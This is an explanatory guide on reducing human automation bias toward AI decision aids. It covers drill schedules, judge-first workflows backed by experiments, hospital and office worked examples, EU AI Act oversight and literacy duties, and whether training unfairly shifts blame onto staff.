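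One month's drill results are a poor basis for discipline because each doctor gets only four drills. A doctor who catches 80% of errors has an 18% chance of missing at least two of the four. A year's results, from 48 drills, would give a fairer picture.

### A refresher schedule

A refresher schedule should be based on the number of cases a person sees as well as the weeks since training, because forgetting depends on time and learned carelessness depends on how much correct advice the person has seen. A doctor who sees 400 of an aid's recommendations a month may need a drill sooner than one who sees 20, but the doctor who sees 20 may need more practice at checking the recommendations.

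For a doctor with 400 cases a month and an aid that errs once in 200, a reasonable starting point would be:

- **A week after the course:** a short test on new cases, with the answers explained, because early tests seem to help people keep what they learned.
- **Every month:** four seeded failures scattered through routine work, including both false alerts and missed problems.
- **Every three months:** a half-hour session with right and wrong advice, in which the doctor has to say which evidence supports or contradicts it.
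- **After a software update:** new cases covering whatever the update changed.

Nobody has tested this schedule. Four seeded failures in 400 cases add 1% to the workload, compared with 20% in Becker's first experiment and 40% in Wolfe's bursts, so they may be too few to change what doctors expect. The quarterly session could partly compensate by including many more errors than usual, provided the trainer then reminds doctors of the aid's real error rate.

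The hospital can use its own results to adjust the intervals. It could randomly assign half the doctors to a session every three months and half to one every six months, the interval airlines use for pilots' proficiency checks. If, after a year, the six-month group catches as many seeded failures as the three-month group and rejects no more correct advice, the hospital can use the longer interval.

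## Choosing between training, a changed workflow, or both

Refreshers and drills are meant to keep people doing a check they could skip. An organisation can instead change the work so that nobody can finish a case without checking, for example by hiding the aid's advice until the person has recorded an answer. A rule like this doesn't rely on people remembering to check, but it takes time on every case and applies only where the organisation can enforce it.

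### A decision procedure

To choose, an organisation needs to know what is going wrong and what each remedy would cost:

1. Find which error occurs. Collect recent cases where the aid was wrong, including problems it failed to report, and count how often staff went along with it.
2. Find out why. Use the logs to see whether staff opened the evidence, then ask them what it showed and how much time they had.
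3. Test whether staff are able to check. Give some of them similar cases without the aid, with all the evidence and plenty of time.
4. Estimate how often the aid fails and what it costs to refuse good advice. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, as in the earlier 1,000-case example, more suspicion can easily add errors.
5. Choose a remedy that fits the cause, try it with some of the staff, and count accepted wrong advice and refused right advice again.

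*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) sorts the causes of automation bias into three groups: the user's knowledge and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and procedures. A staff course directly addresses only the user's knowledge and confidence. If the second step shows that radiologists have 40 seconds per scan, or that the screen hides the evidence, a course will probably change little.

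| What the organisation finds | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Staff can't find the error even with time and evidence | Teach the task itself, or send these cases to someone who can judge them |
| Staff know how to check but lack the time or the evidence | Allow more time, or put the evidence next to the advice |
| Staff could check but rarely do | Require a check on the cases where an error would do most harm |
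| Staff open the evidence but don't take it in | Practice with right and wrong advice, and a question that they can answer only from the evidence |
| Staff miss problems that the aid doesn't report | Have them search before they see the aid's output |
| The aid fails mostly on one recognisable kind of case | Take those cases away from the aid, or warn staff about them by name |

Several of these findings can be true at once. In that case, training should come before a required check, because people who don't know how to do the check will produce only a record that they did it.

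### Judging before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied forcing strategies from medicine to AI advice. They found that making people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that uses these designs should expect complaints and some attempts to get round them.

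*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested one such rule with 240 preservice teachers, students at a Chinese university who had not yet started teaching full-time. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of a seven-expert panel. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

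Yan analysed 218 participants in three groups, after excluding people who failed an attention check or rushed. The first group recorded an answer, saw the AI's advice, then gave a final answer. The second group saw the advice first, answered, and could then reread the scenario and revise. For both groups, six of the 12 recommendations were wrong. The third group worked without AI.

| Final answers | Judged first | Saw advice first |
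|---|---|---|
| Right, after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right, after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice nearly doubled the odds of a right answer when the advice was misleading (odds ratio 1.9, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6), a gain of 16 percentage points. Extra time doesn't explain the gain, since people who saw the advice first spent somewhat longer on the task. When the advice was misleading, people who judged first did about as well as people with no AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

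The people who judged first still used the advice. They changed a wrong answer to the right one in 19.5% of the cases with good advice, and gave up a right answer in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice.

When the advice was good, judging first made no significant difference to accuracy, but it could still reduce it. The odds ratio was 0.82, and the data are compatible with anything from 40% lower odds of a right answer to 13% higher odds. This range matters to an organisation with a reliable aid because it affects how often the AI must be wrong before judging first raises overall accuracy. Going by the percentages in the table, the threshold is about 6% of cases. It is roughly 43% at the unfavourable end of the range, and at the favourable end judging first would help at any error rate.

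The experiment also used only 12 scenarios, always in the same order, and counted an answer as right if it agreed with a panel. It is good evidence that it can matter whether people make their own judgment before or after seeing advice, but the size of the effect could be quite different for experienced staff.

### Whether the benefit outlasts the rule

About two weeks later, 192 of the participants judged six new scenarios without AI. Those who had earlier made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice got 47.2% right, those who had seen the advice first got 40.8%, and those who had never had AI got 45.2%. The two AI groups differed by about six percentage points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +14.4).

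Even a clear difference would have left the main question open, because the later test had no AI, so participants had no advice to resist or look at too early. A better test would remove the rule but keep the AI, then record how often people still formed their own answer first. Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments are also discouraging, because answering first didn't help people learn from the AI's advice.

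For now, an organisation that adopts this rule should plan to keep it. By contrast, people can apply their training to a new aid or to work outside the system that enforces the rule, but they may forget what they learned or stop using it.

A required check can also become a formality, as it did for some of the Berlin students. Staff who have to record a first answer may start entering whatever is quickest. The organisation can look for this by tracking the speed and accuracy of first answers over several months. Practice at using the evidence should make perfunctory checks less likely. Combining methods can help, as the trial of colour cues with trained physicians showed, but no published experiment appears to have compared training, a required first judgment, and both together on the same task.

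### A hospital reading room

Suppose a radiology department reads 20,000 scans a year with an aid that is wrong on 1% of them, mostly because it misses something. A review finds that radiologists went along with 80 of the aid's 200 errors. When they reread those 80 scans without the aid, they find most of the problems, so they are able to catch such errors. They seem to go along with the aid because they search less carefully once they have seen whether it marked anything.

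The department could have radiologists record their own reading before the aid's output appears. This is well suited to preventing omission errors, because radiologists would search the whole image before they could be reassured by seeing that the aid had flagged nothing. If the rule cut the 80 errors to 50 and added 30 seconds to each scan, it would take about 167 hours a year, or five and a half hours for each error avoided. Most hospitals would consider that a reasonable amount of time to avoid missing a cancer.

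Overruling the aid when it is right is the larger risk. The aid is right on 19,800 scans, and if radiologists overruled it on two more in every 1,000 of them, they would add about 40 wrong decisions while avoiding 30. The department can reduce this risk by sending disagreements to a second radiologist instead of defaulting to either the first reading or the aid. If the first radiologist and the aid disagreed on 5% of scans, the department would need 1,000 extra readings a year, or about four each working day.

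Training would play a smaller part here. Radiologists already know how to read scans, so a short session could focus on the kinds of problem this aid misses. Since each radiologist would meet few real errors, the department could insert deliberate failures to check whether the first readings stay careful. It should try the new order with half its radiologists before adopting it, because nobody has tested this combination.

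### An office using a chatbot for research

Staff at an office that uses a chatbot to prepare market reports often ask it about subjects they don't know, and many don't check the answers. The office probably has no idea how often the chatbot is wrong, but it can estimate the error rate by checking 100 factual claims from recent reports. If eight are wrong, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%.

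Recording a first answer would help less here. Someone who has no idea how many electric buses Brazil bought last year can only guess, and a guess is a poor check on the chatbot's figure. Before asking, she could instead write down which source would settle the question, such as the national vehicle register. For a judgment, such as which of two suppliers to choose, she could still record her own view first if she has read the offers.

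This office should start with training, because its staff need to learn how to check the chatbot's answers. They could practise lateral reading on real answers that contain both right and wrong claims. The office could then require writers to link every claim that affects a report's recommendation to a source that they have opened and that doesn't depend on the chatbot. If a report has ten such claims and each takes two minutes, the writer spends 20 minutes checking. A colleague would open a few of the links in each report to see whether they support the claims.

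Rejecting a correct answer also does less harm here than in the reading room, since it usually means only a few more minutes of searching. Office staff can therefore be more suspicious than hospital staff. Someone should still do a separate search first, in case the chatbot leaves out a competitor or a risk.

### What EU law requires

Organisations in the European Union also have legal duties under the AI Act. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. The hospital and the office would normally be deployers.

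*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the EU AI Act's general training duty in July 2026. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development among staff and others who use AI on their behalf, taking into account those people's knowledge, training and intended use of the system. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reasons were that strict duties didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

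Stricter rules, which name automation bias, cover high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on human oversight, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

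The Omnibus postponed these high-risk duties to two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as education and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The later date would probably apply to the hospital's aid. If the same type and model was already on the EU market by then, the aid may not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The office's chatbot would probably fall only under Article 4. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. If the office began using its chatbot for hiring, it would need to reconsider whether only Article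 4 applies.

The law does not prescribe a course. Official guidance on the old Article 4 is still useful, since the new version requires less. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, said organisations had no duty to measure what employees knew. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* explains that they also didn't need certificates and could keep internal records of training. A dated record of who took a course, what it covered and why it suited their work is therefore probably enough for Article 4.

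Article 26 will probably require more, because it concerns whether specific people are competent to oversee a specific system. IAPP warns that many organisations would offer only an organisational chart as proof. Better proof would include how overseers performed when the system's advice was right and when it was wrong, the rules for checking and overruling the system, and evidence that people had the time and authority to follow those rules. Attendance records can't show competence, though the law doesn't explicitly require such a test.

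Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that Article 14 should require measures that reduce automation bias, since it requires oversight to be effective. They fear that providers will treat it as a duty only to supply a notice. Either reading would be difficult to enforce, because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. Experts might have to check the training material and recorded decision times for signs of inattention. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act does not mention the opposite bias, so providers may design systems that lead people to reject too much good advice.

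Training doesn't settle every legal question about decisions that affect people. EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a credit score can count as one if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the law to mean that an automated output can count as the decision even when the official who signs it has been made aware of automation bias.

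### Does training shift the blame?

Critics object that training makes users responsible for faults that others created. Once a company can show that an employee took the course, it can blame the next error on the employee's carelessness, even though the company chose the aid and set the workload, and the provider designed the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier make a related point about the AI Act, which requires awareness of the bias even though some effective measures, such as a lighter workload, might not raise awareness.

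Companies can design against misuse they can foresee, and driving is a clear example. Kahn and colleagues quote David Zipper, a transport researcher at MIT, who criticises the common claim that human error alone causes 94% of American car crashes, because it implies that nobody else could have prevented them. When US safety regulators investigated Tesla's Autopilot, they found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. They also concluded that the design didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged.

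But a better design can't catch every failure either. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks, but drivers could still ignore some of the new features. Someone still has to notice when both the aid and its safeguards fail, which requires knowing what a failure looks like.

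This reply justifies training, but it doesn't justify blaming people whenever the training fails. Many of the Berlin students followed a false diagnosis despite their training, and an error that common is weak evidence that any one person was careless. Before holding an employee responsible, an organisation could give the same case to several trained colleagues, with the same screen and time limit, and without telling them that the aid is wrong. If many of them make the same mistake, the organisation should change the work or the aid before retraining anyone.
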